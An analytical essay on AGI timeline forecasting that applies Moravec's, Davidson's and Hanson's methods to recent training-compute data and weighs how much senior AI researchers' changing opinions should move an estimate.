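The roboticist Hans Moravec made this argument in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and again in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The 1998 paper bases its estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions a second to do the retina's job. The brain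 is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives an estimate of 100 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain.

Until 1990, AI programs ran on about a hundred-millionth of the computing power that Moravec estimated would match the human brain. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI laboratories used the improvement to buy cheaper machines for more people instead of faster ones. In the 1960s, a machine that ran a million instructions a second cost a laboratory millions of dollars. By the mid-1980s, a researcher could have a desktop machine of the same speed for $10,000. The power available to each program started to double every year only after 1990, and it reached 500 million instructions a second by 1998. Moravec concluded that AI had "marked time" for thirty of its first fifty years, and he expected cheap machines to match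 the brain in the 2020s.

Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power from one trillion operations a second in the 1970s to ten trillion in his 1988 book and 100 trillion in 1998. But his later hardware forecasts were good. In 1988 he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach ten trillion operations a second before 2010, and in 2004 Virginia Tech reached that speed with 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. The best graphics cards for home computers now perform roughly 100 trillion operations a second.

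A computer that only matches the brain's speed would need thirty years to do as much computation as a brain does in its first thirty years. Moravec saw this, and expected manufacturers to train robots on machines perhaps a thousand times as powerful, which would shorten the thirty years to eleven days, and then copy the results.

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, disagreed. He thought the computers of the time were already powerful enough and that the field needed a few theoretical breakthroughs. If he was right, the early years should be counted.

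In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) questioned how much of the delay Moravec could blame on hardware. He asked why, if computing power per researcher sets the pace, most researchers shouldn't be dismissed and the rest given supercomputers. Moravec replied with a simple model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have brain-scale machines in year 20, and ten researchers with the same total budget would have them in year 14. But he said ten people could not do enough trial and error, so even Moravec thought that progress depended on the amount of human work as well as on the machines.

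Hanson also pointed out that Moravec's best examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to need so much computing power. Those researchers had chosen problems that they thought depended on how much knowledge a program contained. Later history partly supports both men. Language models acquired their knowledge through enormous amounts of computation, but they drew it from text that people had put online. Far less text would have been available to train a model in 1975, even on a very fast computer.

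*The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, gives another reason to discount the early decades. Sutton argued that general methods that exploit computation, chiefly search and learning, eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge, as happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers keep building in knowledge because it helps right away, but the general methods overtake it as computation gets cheaper. If Sutton is right, the failure of expert systems is weak evidence about today's systems, which learn from data. But he doesn't specify how much computation is enough, so his argument alone could be used to excuse any number of failures.

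### Researchers and computation as trials

Davidson quantified this argument by redefining a trial. In one version, a trial is a 4% rise in the total years of work that researchers have done. He used percentages because he expected diminishing returns, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 years of work counts the same as going from 100 to 200. The number of American researchers in all fields grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, so an ordinary field gets about one trial a year.

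AI grew faster, with the number of peer-reviewed AI papers rising by about 11% a year over two decades, though other measures of the field's growth ranged from 3% to 21%. At 11%, each year contains about 2.6 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, 164 failures up to 2020 and 41 new trials by 2036, the formula for updating on failure gives 41/504, or 8%. This is only double the 4% from counting years, because faster growth also means more past failures.

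A count of human researchers is becoming harder to interpret, because AI systems now do some of the research. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026. Counting each agent as a researcher would enormously increase the number of trials, but it would be premature. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that led its capability index, on real tasks from its staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

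Davidson's other alternative trial is a 20% rise in the computation used for the largest training run to date. To get this figure, he used OpenAI's finding that better methods had cut the computation needed for a fixed score in image recognition 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total research work had roughly doubled in that time. He therefore assumed that 1% more research helps as much as 5% more computation, which makes a 4% rise in research equivalent to a 20% rise in computation.

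The exchange rate between computation and research is uncertain, and the result depends on it. With a starting point of 1/300 and cautious spending, Davidson found a 7% chance of AGI by 2036. The chance rises to 13% if 1% more computation helps as much as 1% more research, and falls to 4.4% if 10% more computation is needed to give the same help.

The computation used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If each 20% rise in computation counts as one trial, a year contains about nine trials, since nine such rises multiply computation by 5.2. Davidson's central estimate from computation was a 15% chance by 2036, with a range of 2% to 22%.

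### Davidson's forecasts and what happened

When Davidson wrote, the largest training run was GPT-3's, which used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and cost about $4.6 million. He assumed computation would become 100 times cheaper by 2036. In his cautious case, the largest run would cost $100 million by then, and in his bold case, $100 billion. He gave the two cases nearly equal weight, so the 15% is roughly the average of 11% from the cautious case and 20% from the bold one.

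Developers passed the cautious spending figure within five years. xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, cost around $500 million to train, by Epoch AI's estimate, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Davidson's cautious case implies a run of about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2036, so Grok 4 used more than three-quarters of that computation eleven years early. If each 20% rise in computation counts as one trial, the cautious case allowed for 42 trials between 2020 and 2036. About 41 had taken place by the time Grok 4 appeared, and by most accounts none produced AGI.

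In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. A larger run may well have gone unreported, because developers often withhold compute figures and Epoch AI has to estimate some of them from benchmark scores. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's forecasting question *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether any run will reach 10²⁷ FLOP, only twice Grok 4's total, before June 2027.

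### A human lifetime and the whole of evolution

The weak-machine argument depends on an estimate of when machines stop being too weak, and Davidson took two from colleagues at Open Philanthropy. Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate is that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would be enough to match the brain at cognitive tasks, which is ten times Moravec's last figure. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at that rate a brain does the equivalent of 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of thirty, which Davidson calls the lifetime anchor. The evolution anchor is 10⁴¹ FLOP, Ajeya Cotra's estimate of the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals that led to human intelligence. For each anchor, Davidson assumed a 50% chance that developers would have built AGI by the time a single run used that much computation.

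He thought the lifetime figure was probably too low and the evolution figure probably too high. A baby starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while a neural network starts with random weights, so it may have to learn in training much of what the baby inherits. But evolution did not select specifically for intelligence, so engineers who aim for it directly may need far less computation.

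The largest training runs passed the lifetime anchor between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Grok 4's training used about 500 times the anchor's computation. Even if the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, as the neuroscience researcher Anders Sandberg proposed in reply to Moravec, Grok 4's training used about 50 lifetimes' worth. The evolution anchor is still 200 trillion times larger than Grok 4's run, and reaching it would take about twenty more years if training computation kept growing fivefold a year.

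Training runs have passed the lifetime anchor without producing AGI, so anyone who was sure that a lifetime's computation would be enough was wrong. This is only mild evidence against Davidson's version, which gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 10²⁴ FLOP and about 53% by the amount used to train Grok 4, so the absence of AGI should surprise a forecaster who used it about as much as losing a coin toss.

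Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected all such comparisons in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He observed that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would infer that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. In his view, brains and machines use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to how much the other needs, and the amount a machine needs changes whenever researchers find a better method. He cited Moravec as an early example of the mistake, saying he had expected AGI around 2010. Readers objected that 2010 was Moravec's date for a supercomputer, and that in the same book he expected human-level machines in about forty years, or 2028. Holden Karnofsky replied that brain comparisons were useful for setting loose bounds on what AGI might need, even if they could not identify the year it would arrive.

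Yudkowsky was right that the lifetime figure is not a threshold, since nothing special seems to have happened at 10²⁴ FLOP. Karnofsky's weaker claim has held up better. Systems that write useful software and prove hard theorems appeared once training runs reached roughly the scale of a human lifetime, after decades in which machines many millions of times weaker produced nothing like them. That doesn't prove such scale was necessary, because somebody may yet find a method that would have worked on a much smaller computer, as McCarthy believed.

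### Whether computation is the bottleneck

GPT-5 is an awkward case for forecasts based on computing power because OpenAI very likely trained it with less computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet it was better at many useful tasks. Epoch AI attributes this to the training method behind reasoning models, which made it possible to match a model's performance with about a tenth of the computation in the earlier stage of training. OpenAI had not yet learned to apply that method at GPT-4.5's scale, and it was under pressure from competitors to release a model soon.

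Davidson counts a run as a trial only if it uses more computation than any earlier run, so GPT-5 was not a trial. Most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its computation. The period contained at most six trials if those models were the real attempts at AGI, or 22 if the largest runs were, because their computation grew fivefold. The definition also implies that AGI can't arrive in a year when nobody sets a new record for computation, however good that year's ideas are.

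Davidson would have preferred to count all the computation used in AI research, including experiments, but that is harder to measure. Counted that way, the trials slowed much less. OpenAI's projected spending on computation for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller.

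### How long fivefold growth can last

A shortage of chips may explain part of the pause. GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the trend of earlier GPT models, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A training run of that size would take at least 200,000 specialised chips, and OpenAI had around 500,000 for all purposes at the start of 2025. The limit could be temporary, because more data centres can be built, though that takes time.

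Other limits will last longer. Epoch AI found that the amount of new computing capacity installed worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Leading developers can expand faster than the supply for a while, because together they probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. They have also been making each training run longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects that this growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers add chips faster.

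Money for more computing power has not run out yet. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. But by June, the largest cloud companies were on course to be investing more by the end of the year than their operations brought in, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

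Ten years of fivefold growth a year would require a run about ten million times the size of Grok 4's. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, the amount of computation a dollar buys grew roughly fifteenfold. Even if that gain were repeated every five years, the 2036 run would cost about $20 trillion, compared with about $20 billion if growth were 2.5 times a year. The slower rate, or a few more fast years followed by a sharp slowdown, is therefore much more plausible for a whole decade.

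The table applies Davidson's methods to 2027–2036, taking Grok 4 as the largest training run so far and assuming that 2026 ends without AGI. Davidson's evolution anchor excludes failures below 10²¹ FLOP, about two weeks of a brain's computation, because he thought developers would need at least that much to test an AGI. The last row spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the factors of ten between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ and assigns the other 20% to larger amounts.

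| Method | Failures so far | AGI in 2027–2036 if computation grows 5 times a year | If it grows 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years, starting at 1/300 | 70 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 20% rises in computation, starting at 1/300 | 264 | 14% | 8% |
| Lifetime anchor | 264 | 15% | 9% |
| Evolution anchor | 72 | 21% | 13% |
| Log-uniform, 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ FLOP | not counted | 36% | 21% |

Even with slower growth, every method that counts computation gives an estimate at least three times as high as counting years does. Sceptics who rely on seventy years without success therefore have to defend the year as the right unit. They could argue that AI still lacks a necessary idea, and that larger data centres do not make such ideas arrive faster.

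### Failures on powerful machines

A forecaster who leaves out the early failures still has to count the recent ones in full. Moving the start of the count to 2000 raised Davidson's high-end estimates for 2036 from 15% to 25% when he counted researchers, and from 22% to 28% when he counted computation, because it removed most of the failures. But if the count starts at 10²¹ FLOP, there had been 31 failed trials by the time of GPT-3 and 72 by Grok 4, so more than half of the failures happened in the roughly five years between those models.

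The failed trials between GPT-3 and Grok 4 matter most to people who thought computing power was the only thing missing. Suppose one of them gave the first trial after 10²¹ FLOP a 1/20 chance of success. She should have given the next trial a 1/51 chance after GPT-3 and a 1/92 chance after Grok 4, a drop of nearly half in five years. For someone who uses the evolution anchor, the same failures lower the estimate from 1/285 to 1/326.

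A sceptic can therefore make a better argument than pointing to seventy years of research. Since 2020, developers have had more computation than a human brain uses in a lifetime, along with billions of dollars and most of the text on the internet, and by most accounts they still haven't built AGI. Five years of that effort are stronger evidence than the thirty years that Moravec dismissed.

The reply is that a count of failures ignores most of the abilities described earlier, which those same years produced. Under the log-uniform distribution, failures also raise the chance that the next factor of ten in computing power will produce AGI. Each factor of ten had a 4% chance at the start, and the next one now has a 5.2% chance, because the failures have ruled out part of the range in which AGI was expected. This reasoning applies only if the forecaster is fairly confident that 10⁴¹ FLOP would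 be enough.

If the computation used in the largest run grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would reach nearly five million human lifetimes' worth by 2036. If that run also failed to produce AGI, it would be very hard to attribute the failure to a lack of computing power.

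## How much weight the judgement of senior researchers deserves

A count of failed trials doesn't distinguish attempts that came close from those that got nowhere. People who have spent decades in AI may be able to tell the difference, and sceptics often point out that such people expect a long wait. The main evidence for this claim is an informal survey by Robin Hanson, the economist who questioned Moravec's explanation of AI's decades of slow progress.

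### Hanson's survey

Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993. After attending a 2012 conference on probability in AI, he guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* that in twenty years the field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability, without noticeably speeding up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years he asked researchers in other subfields for similar estimates, mostly when he met them at conferences and talks.

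He asked about each subfield as people had defined it twenty years earlier. Otherwise researchers could define their subfields by whatever had since succeeded, and every subfield would seem to have made great progress.

If a subfield covers a share *f* of the distance in twenty years and keeps up that pace, the whole distance takes 20/*f* years, of which 20/*f* − 20 remain. An answer of 10% leaves 180 years, and 5% leaves 380. The table applies this formula to some answers in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*.

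| Researcher | Subfield | Share covered in twenty years | Human level at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 2392 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 2192 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Language | 20% | 2093 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 2196 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | 2396 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | under 1% | after 3994 |
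| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | all of it | before 1993 |

Constraint satisfaction means finding values that obey a set of rules, as in drawing up a timetable. When Hanson asked him, Faltings said that programs had passed human ability at this twenty years earlier, and Kautz agreed. But Francesca Rossi, an expert in the closely related field of constraint reasoning, said that her field had covered only 10% of the distance to human-level ability and was slowing down. Their answers probably differed so much because they had different ideas of what human-level ability in the subject would be, rather than of what the programs could do.

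The dates are also very sensitive to small changes in the answers. A researcher who says 5% could probably just as easily have said 8%, which would cut the remaining time from 380 years to 230.

These people estimated percentages and did not predict that AGI would arrive in 2392. Hanson concluded from their estimates that at past rates the field probably had at least a century to go. When surveys at the time asked researchers directly for a date, the typical answer was thirty or forty years away. *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (Grace, 2015) lists possible reasons for the discrepancy. People may be too optimistic when asked for a date, as they often are about their own projects, and Hanson's question may correct for that by making them look at past progress. But he surveyed people in conversation, and their answers matched his own opinion, so he may have led them to be modest or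 to agree with him. The researchers may also have had reasons to expect faster progress than in the past.

None of the researchers Hanson asked in 2012 had seen progress accelerate. Between 2014 and 2016, four people reported some acceleration, and three of them placed it in the previous few years, around the time AlexNet made deep learning popular. An average over twenty years gives those few years little weight.

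### Veterans and newcomers

In 2016 AI Impacts asked a similar question in a survey of machine learning researchers. Each respondent named a subfield, said how long they had worked in it, and estimated what fraction of the distance to human-level ability the subfield had covered in that time. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates these answers and Hanson's in the same way, assuming that AI reaches human level when the median subfield does.

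| Group | Respondents | Median years to human level, counted from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 |

The figure of 372 years comes from a 5% answer given in 2012, which implies a wait of 380 years from then, or 372 from 2020. Hanson suggested that the 2016 figure might be lower because he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their subfield. AI Impacts checked and found that people with more experience did give longer estimates. But even the answers from the eight veterans in the 2016 survey implied a much shorter wait than those from Hanson's respondents. Part of the remaining gap may be because the 2016 survey covered only machine learning and left out areas of slow progress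 such as analogical reasoning.

One of AI Impacts' two explanations for the difference between veterans and newcomers is that most of the progress was recent, so newcomers had seen only the fast part. Suppose a subfield covered 2% of the distance between 1996 and 2006 and 8% between 2006 and 2016, leaving 90%. A researcher who started in 1996 has seen an average of 0.5% a year and extrapolates to 180 more years. One who started in 2006 has seen 0.8% a year and extrapolates to about 112. They agree on every fact about the subfield, but the newcomer has the better estimate of its current speed.

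This effect would have to be very strong to account for the whole gap. Counted from 2016, the veterans' median is 146 years and the newcomers' is 28, so the newcomers would have to have seen progress about five times as fast. If a typical veteran had 25 years in the subfield and a typical newcomer four, more than four-fifths of the progress in those 25 years would have to fall in the last four. That is possible, since deep learning took over many subfields in those years and 67% of all respondents reported acceleration, but it is a strong assumption.

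The other explanation is that less experienced researchers overestimate how much recent progress matters. A newcomer sees error rates halve and thinks the subfield's problems are nearly solved, while a veteran has seen other methods improve quickly and then stall. If so, the veterans' longer estimates are better. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because it had no question about how much progress was made before respondents entered the field.

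Eight people are also too few to establish what veterans think. Even if they were a random sample, a 93% confidence interval for the median would run from the second-shortest answer to the second-longest, and one of the eight answers implied more than a thousand years. Some respondents may also not have thought hard about the question. Answers about machine learning as a whole implied 32 years, while answers about narrow subfields implied 44, even though the whole would presumably take at least as long as its parts.

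### What 372 more years of past trends would mean

Mark Xu, writing up an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman, objected to the extrapolation itself. If AI progresses for another 372 years as it did in the twenty years before 2012, whatever drove that progress must presumably continue too, including the rapid fall in the price of computers.

They assumed that the price of computation falls tenfold every 7.7 years. Over 372 years that happens about 48 times, so a dollar buys about 10⁴⁸ times as much computation. World output, growing at 3.5% a year, becomes more than 10⁵ times as large. If spending on the largest training run stays a constant share of world output, the run uses about 10⁵³ times as much computation. GPT-3 used roughly 10²³ FLOP, so the run that reaches human level would use about 10⁷⁶ FLOP.

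Xu and Shulman knew that no computer could perform this much computation. It is far more than ordinary computers could perform with all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth, and 10³⁵ times the evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP. It's very hard to believe that engineers will need so much more computation than evolution did. Xu and Shulman therefore reject the assumption that each tenfold increase in computation will cover the same small share of the distance as before.

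Their argument is much weaker against shorter estimates. The veterans' estimate of 142 years implies about 10⁴³ FLOP, a hundred times the evolution anchor, which is implausibly high but not absurd. The same calculation for the whole 2016 survey's estimate of 36 years gives about 10²⁸ FLOP, only about thirty times the compute used to train Grok 4.

Compound interest shows how assuming a steady pace can mislead. One dollar growing at 10% a year takes 217 years to become a billion dollars, which is 10% of the way to ten billion. Someone who assumed a constant pace would expect to wait almost two thousand more years, but the other nine billion take only 24. Similarly, chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of evolution's history had passed, and their brains are more than a tenth the size of ours, yet few people would say that a machine as clever as a chimpanzee was 99% of the way to human ability.

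Grace suggests that people may think of steady exponential growth as a constant pace, which might explain why some of Hanson's respondents saw no acceleration. A subfield that covered 5% of the distance in the past twenty years would need 380 more years to reach 100% at a constant pace, but about 86 if the share covered doubles every twenty years.

A defender of the long estimate can reply that computation isn't what limits progress. If researchers wouldn't know how to build AGI even with an unlimited computer, the 5% measures how fast people have ideas, and the absurd amount of computation is irrelevant. This position is reasonable and close to McCarthy's. Hanson can't easily adopt it, because he has suggested that better algorithms come mostly from better hardware, which lets researchers try ideas that used to need too much computation. The defender also has to explain why progress followed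 so closely when computation grew quickly after 2012.

Another objection is that evolution may have been lucky. Observers can find themselves only on planets where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was, so our existence doesn't show that 10⁴¹ operations would normally be enough. Xu and Shulman don't think luck conceals much extra difficulty, partly because similar abilities evolved more than once. Even if they are right, their argument only removes the estimate of 372 years and does not supply another date.

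### The old answers in 2026

The answers about language now look far too pessimistic. Even Cardie, the most optimistic of those who thought language programs were still below human level, implied that they would not reach it until 2093. Language models in 2026 translate, summarise and answer questions well enough to do much of what her field was trying to do in 1993. Kautz gave only 10%, but his remark that progress had sped up noticeably in the previous five years was a better guide than his percentage.

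Mitchell's 5% for analogical reasoning also seems hard to defend. Solving ARC-AGI-2's coloured-grid puzzles is close to what researchers mean by analogy, and the best score on them is now over 90%. Mitchell could fairly answer that such puzzles are a small part of human analogy.

Explanations that people can understand are a mixed case. In 2017 Thore Husfeldt thought this subfield had covered less than 0.5% of the distance. Chatbots now explain almost anything on request, but nobody has extracted a readable argument from the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

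The roboticists' answers have held up much better. Today's most advanced robots can do complex tasks they have practised but are very likely to fail at anything outside their training data, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The startup Physical Intelligence counts it as a sign of progress that its model nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had never been trained to do. Dollar's "less than 1%" may be too low, but he was right that progress on robot hands would be slow.

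These comparisons are selective, because they cover only a few of the subfields and nobody has asked the original respondents to grade their own answers. Still, extrapolation failed worst for language, where methods changed completely soon after the respondents answered. The roboticists' answers are stronger evidence against an early date for HLMI, which requires physical work, than against an early date for AGI.

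### What long experience adds and what it distorts

Senior researchers remember earlier waves of excitement. Brooks saw a talk in 1987 about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich, and rode in one of Google's self-driving cars in 2012. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) argues that people often confuse the pace of hype with the pace of research or adoption. He thinks a new research idea usually needs ten to twenty years before it works reliably in a laboratory, and that even software typically takes twenty years or more to spread. By these estimates, someone who entered the field in 2020 has not yet seen an idea go from its beginnings to widespread use.

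But a researcher who has seen three methods fail may expect the fourth to fail for the same reason, even if that reason no longer applies. Veterans who now promote methods they helped to invent are easy to suspect of this. Sutton has founded a company to build AI that learns continually from its own experience, and Yann LeCun has spent years arguing for his alternative to language models. Attachment to an old method isn't always a mistake, though. Brooks recalls that people declared neural networks dead many times and that a few stubborn researchers carried on. Hinton and LeCun were among them, and anyone who dismissed them in 2005 as attached to an outdated method would have missed the most important development in the field.

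How recently a researcher has worked with current systems can matter more than their age. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer with less than twenty years in AI, said in October 2025 that AI agents would take another decade to make work, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). Two months later, he tried some new coding agents and said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He was talking about programming and did not give a new date for AGI. But if two months could change an active programmer's view that much, the opinion of someone who last looked closely in 2023 deserves much less weight than their years in the field alone would justify.

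LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). Its investors are paying for an alternative to language models, so LeCun profits if people expect language models to disappoint. Sutton has a similar interest in his new company, Oak Lab, which aims to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, 2026). These interests are a good reason to discount what the two say about their rivals' methods, but a weaker reason to discount a late date for AGI, because founders usually want investors to believe that their own method will work soon.

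Journalists choose which veterans the public hears from. They prefer famous people with strong opinions, and can attach a famous name to somebody else's forecast. In November 2026, a headline from the Turkish broadcaster NTV said that the "father of AI", Geoffrey Hinton, had warned that humanity could lose control in three years. *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026), the article under that headline, attributes the three-year figure to Paul Christiano, a much younger safety researcher. Hinton only calls it worrying.

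Modellers who forecast AGI often give little weight to experts in general. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) justifies building a model partly on the grounds that experts are far from a consensus and that most of them don't seem to have thought much about forecasting AGI. Even a senior researcher may have worked on computer vision for twenty years without thinking much about when AGI will arrive.

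### Clarke's law and Rutherford's moonshine

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed in 1962 that an eminent old scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible and very probably wrong when he calls it impossible. People quote this law against sceptical senior researchers, but it doesn't cover predictions about dates. Few senior researchers call AGI impossible, and the view that it is possible but at least fifty years away is consistent with both halves of the law.

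The favourite example is Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus. In 1933, twelve years before the United States dropped two atom bombs on Japan, he dismissed hopes of using atomic energy as "moonshine". In *England 1933* (1967), the physicist Leo Szilard recalls thinking about this remark while walking through London that autumn, when he suddenly saw how a nuclear chain reaction might work.

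Rutherford was more careful than this story suggests. He was speaking of what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal" (Badash, 1986). The physics blog Backreaction (2011) explains that he was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons from a new accelerator, which is a hopeless way to produce power. The nucleus repels protons, and even fast particles hit one directly only about once in a million tries, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr shared Rutherford's doubts.

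Szilard's idea was to use neutrons, which the nucleus does not repel because they have no electric charge. But the Nuclear Secrecy Blog points out that he didn't know which element would sustain the reaction, and that the discovery of fission was still more than five years away. It is also uncertain when he had the idea. According to BBC's *A Point of View*, he said in one version of the story that it came to him as soon as he read the newspaper report, and in another that it took him weeks.

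Rutherford was right about the method he knew, but anyone who took his remark as a forecast for the next two decades was badly wrong, because a different method worked. Similarly, a senior researcher who says today that language models will never become AGI may be right about language models and still be a poor guide to when AGI will arrive.

The example is also cherry-picked. People rarely retell cases in which an eminent physicist correctly called something impossible, such as a perpetual motion machine, because nothing happened afterwards. A fair test of Clarke's law would list every such judgement by a prominent scientist and count how many were wrong. The list would include some correct sceptics from AI's own history. Claude Shannon and John Pierce, both eminent, were cautious in the early 1960s and were right to doubt the optimists.

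Another story from the same period shows why it is useful to ask a sceptic for a probability. If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* reports that when Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi about chain reactions, Fermi first answered "Nuts!", then said he meant a remote possibility, and finally put it at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if it means we may die of it. A senior researcher who calls AGI "far off" may also have in mind a probability that a listener would find surprisingly high.

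### Who changed their minds

Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he used to think that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He had been impressed by what language models could do and by the way copies of a program can share what each one learns. In November 2026 his estimate was three to ten years, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026).

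That month Hinton said he had been scaring people by telling them it might happen within ten years, but that Christiano talks about the next 18 months, which Hinton finds terrifying (Freedom Bunker, *That’s Terrifying*, 2026). He did not adopt the shorter estimate. In September he had told reporters in Washington that AI was now designing better AI (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026).

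Bengio also came to expect human-level AI sooner. In 2023 he told a United States Senate committee that he and other researchers had once thought it was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades. He had changed his mind because of the abilities of the latest systems.

LeCun's views have changed much less. In February 2026 he said that AGI was still years away and that language models were a dead end on the way there, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. His criticism was milder in June, when he called building better language models "kind of a slow way", Observer reports. He also said that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center" within the next year, but somebody who expects AGI in 2030 could agree with that.

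Forlini (2026) notes in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried about the risks of AI. This disagreement about risk is separate from the question of when AI will surpass people, though newspapers often conflate the two. A person can, for example, expect AGI in five years and think it will be easy to control.

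Brooks remains the most sceptical of the well-known veterans, but he doesn't deny recent progress. In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, Brooks (2026) credits neural networks and reinforcement learning with "tremendous success after success" and compares them to steam power, which transformed the world repeatedly for almost two hundred years and then stopped being the best answer to new problems. He writes that the same may happen to current methods, but nobody knows when. This is a good warning against certainty but a weak argument for a late date, because deep learning has been dominant for only about 14 years and would have most of its successes ahead of it if it lasted as long as steam.

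Sutton is as critical of current methods as LeCun, but he has given fairly early dates. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. Soon after he won the Turing Award, he put the chance of human-level AI at one in four within five years and one in two within fifteen, according to IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*. In July 2026 he told a conference that AGI might take five, ten or even twenty years (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*). He seems to think the missing ideas are close, perhaps because he is working on them.

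Of these five people, only Brooks clearly expects to wait more than twenty years, and his date of 2050 or later is for a robot. Five famous people are not a representative sample of veterans, but a sceptic who says that the most experienced people in AI think the goal is far off now needs to specify which people they mean.

### How much one opinion should move an estimate

Suppose Anna has already considered the missed dates and the years without AGI, and thinks AGI is equally likely to be near or far off. Then a veteran researcher tells her that it is far off. The numbers that follow are invented.

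If Anna ignored the history of AI, she might think a veteran researcher would say AGI is far off with 80% probability if it is and 50% if it is near. That likelihood ratio of 1.6 would raise her probability that AGI is far off from 50% to 62%. But the veteran saw expert systems collapse and colleagues miss their own deadlines, so he would probably be gloomy even if AGI were near. Given that history, Anna thinks he would say "far off" with 85% probability if it is and 70% if it isn't. The ratio falls to 1.21, and her probability rises only to 55%. The 62% estimate is higher because it counts the history twice, once in her initial 50% and again in his opinion.

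Asking more veterans helps less when their opinions aren't independent. Five independent opinions with a ratio of 1.21 each would take her to about 73%. But if all five learned their caution from the same AI winter, they are largely repeating one piece of evidence, and she should stay much closer to 55%.

When a group is usually cautious, a change of mind by one of its members is stronger evidence than the usual answer. Suppose a veteran researcher has a 30% chance of saying AGI is near if it is near, and a 15% chance if it is far off. That answer is then twice as likely if AGI is near, so hearing it raises a listener's probability that AGI is near from 50% to 67%. Hinton's and Bengio's reversals therefore deserve more attention than Brooks's consistency.

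But Anna can double-count those too. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds largely because of systems that anyone can use, so if she has already raised her estimate because of those systems, their reaction adds little. Hinton's alarm in November was a response to Christiano's forecast, so she should also be careful about counting it as additional evidence.

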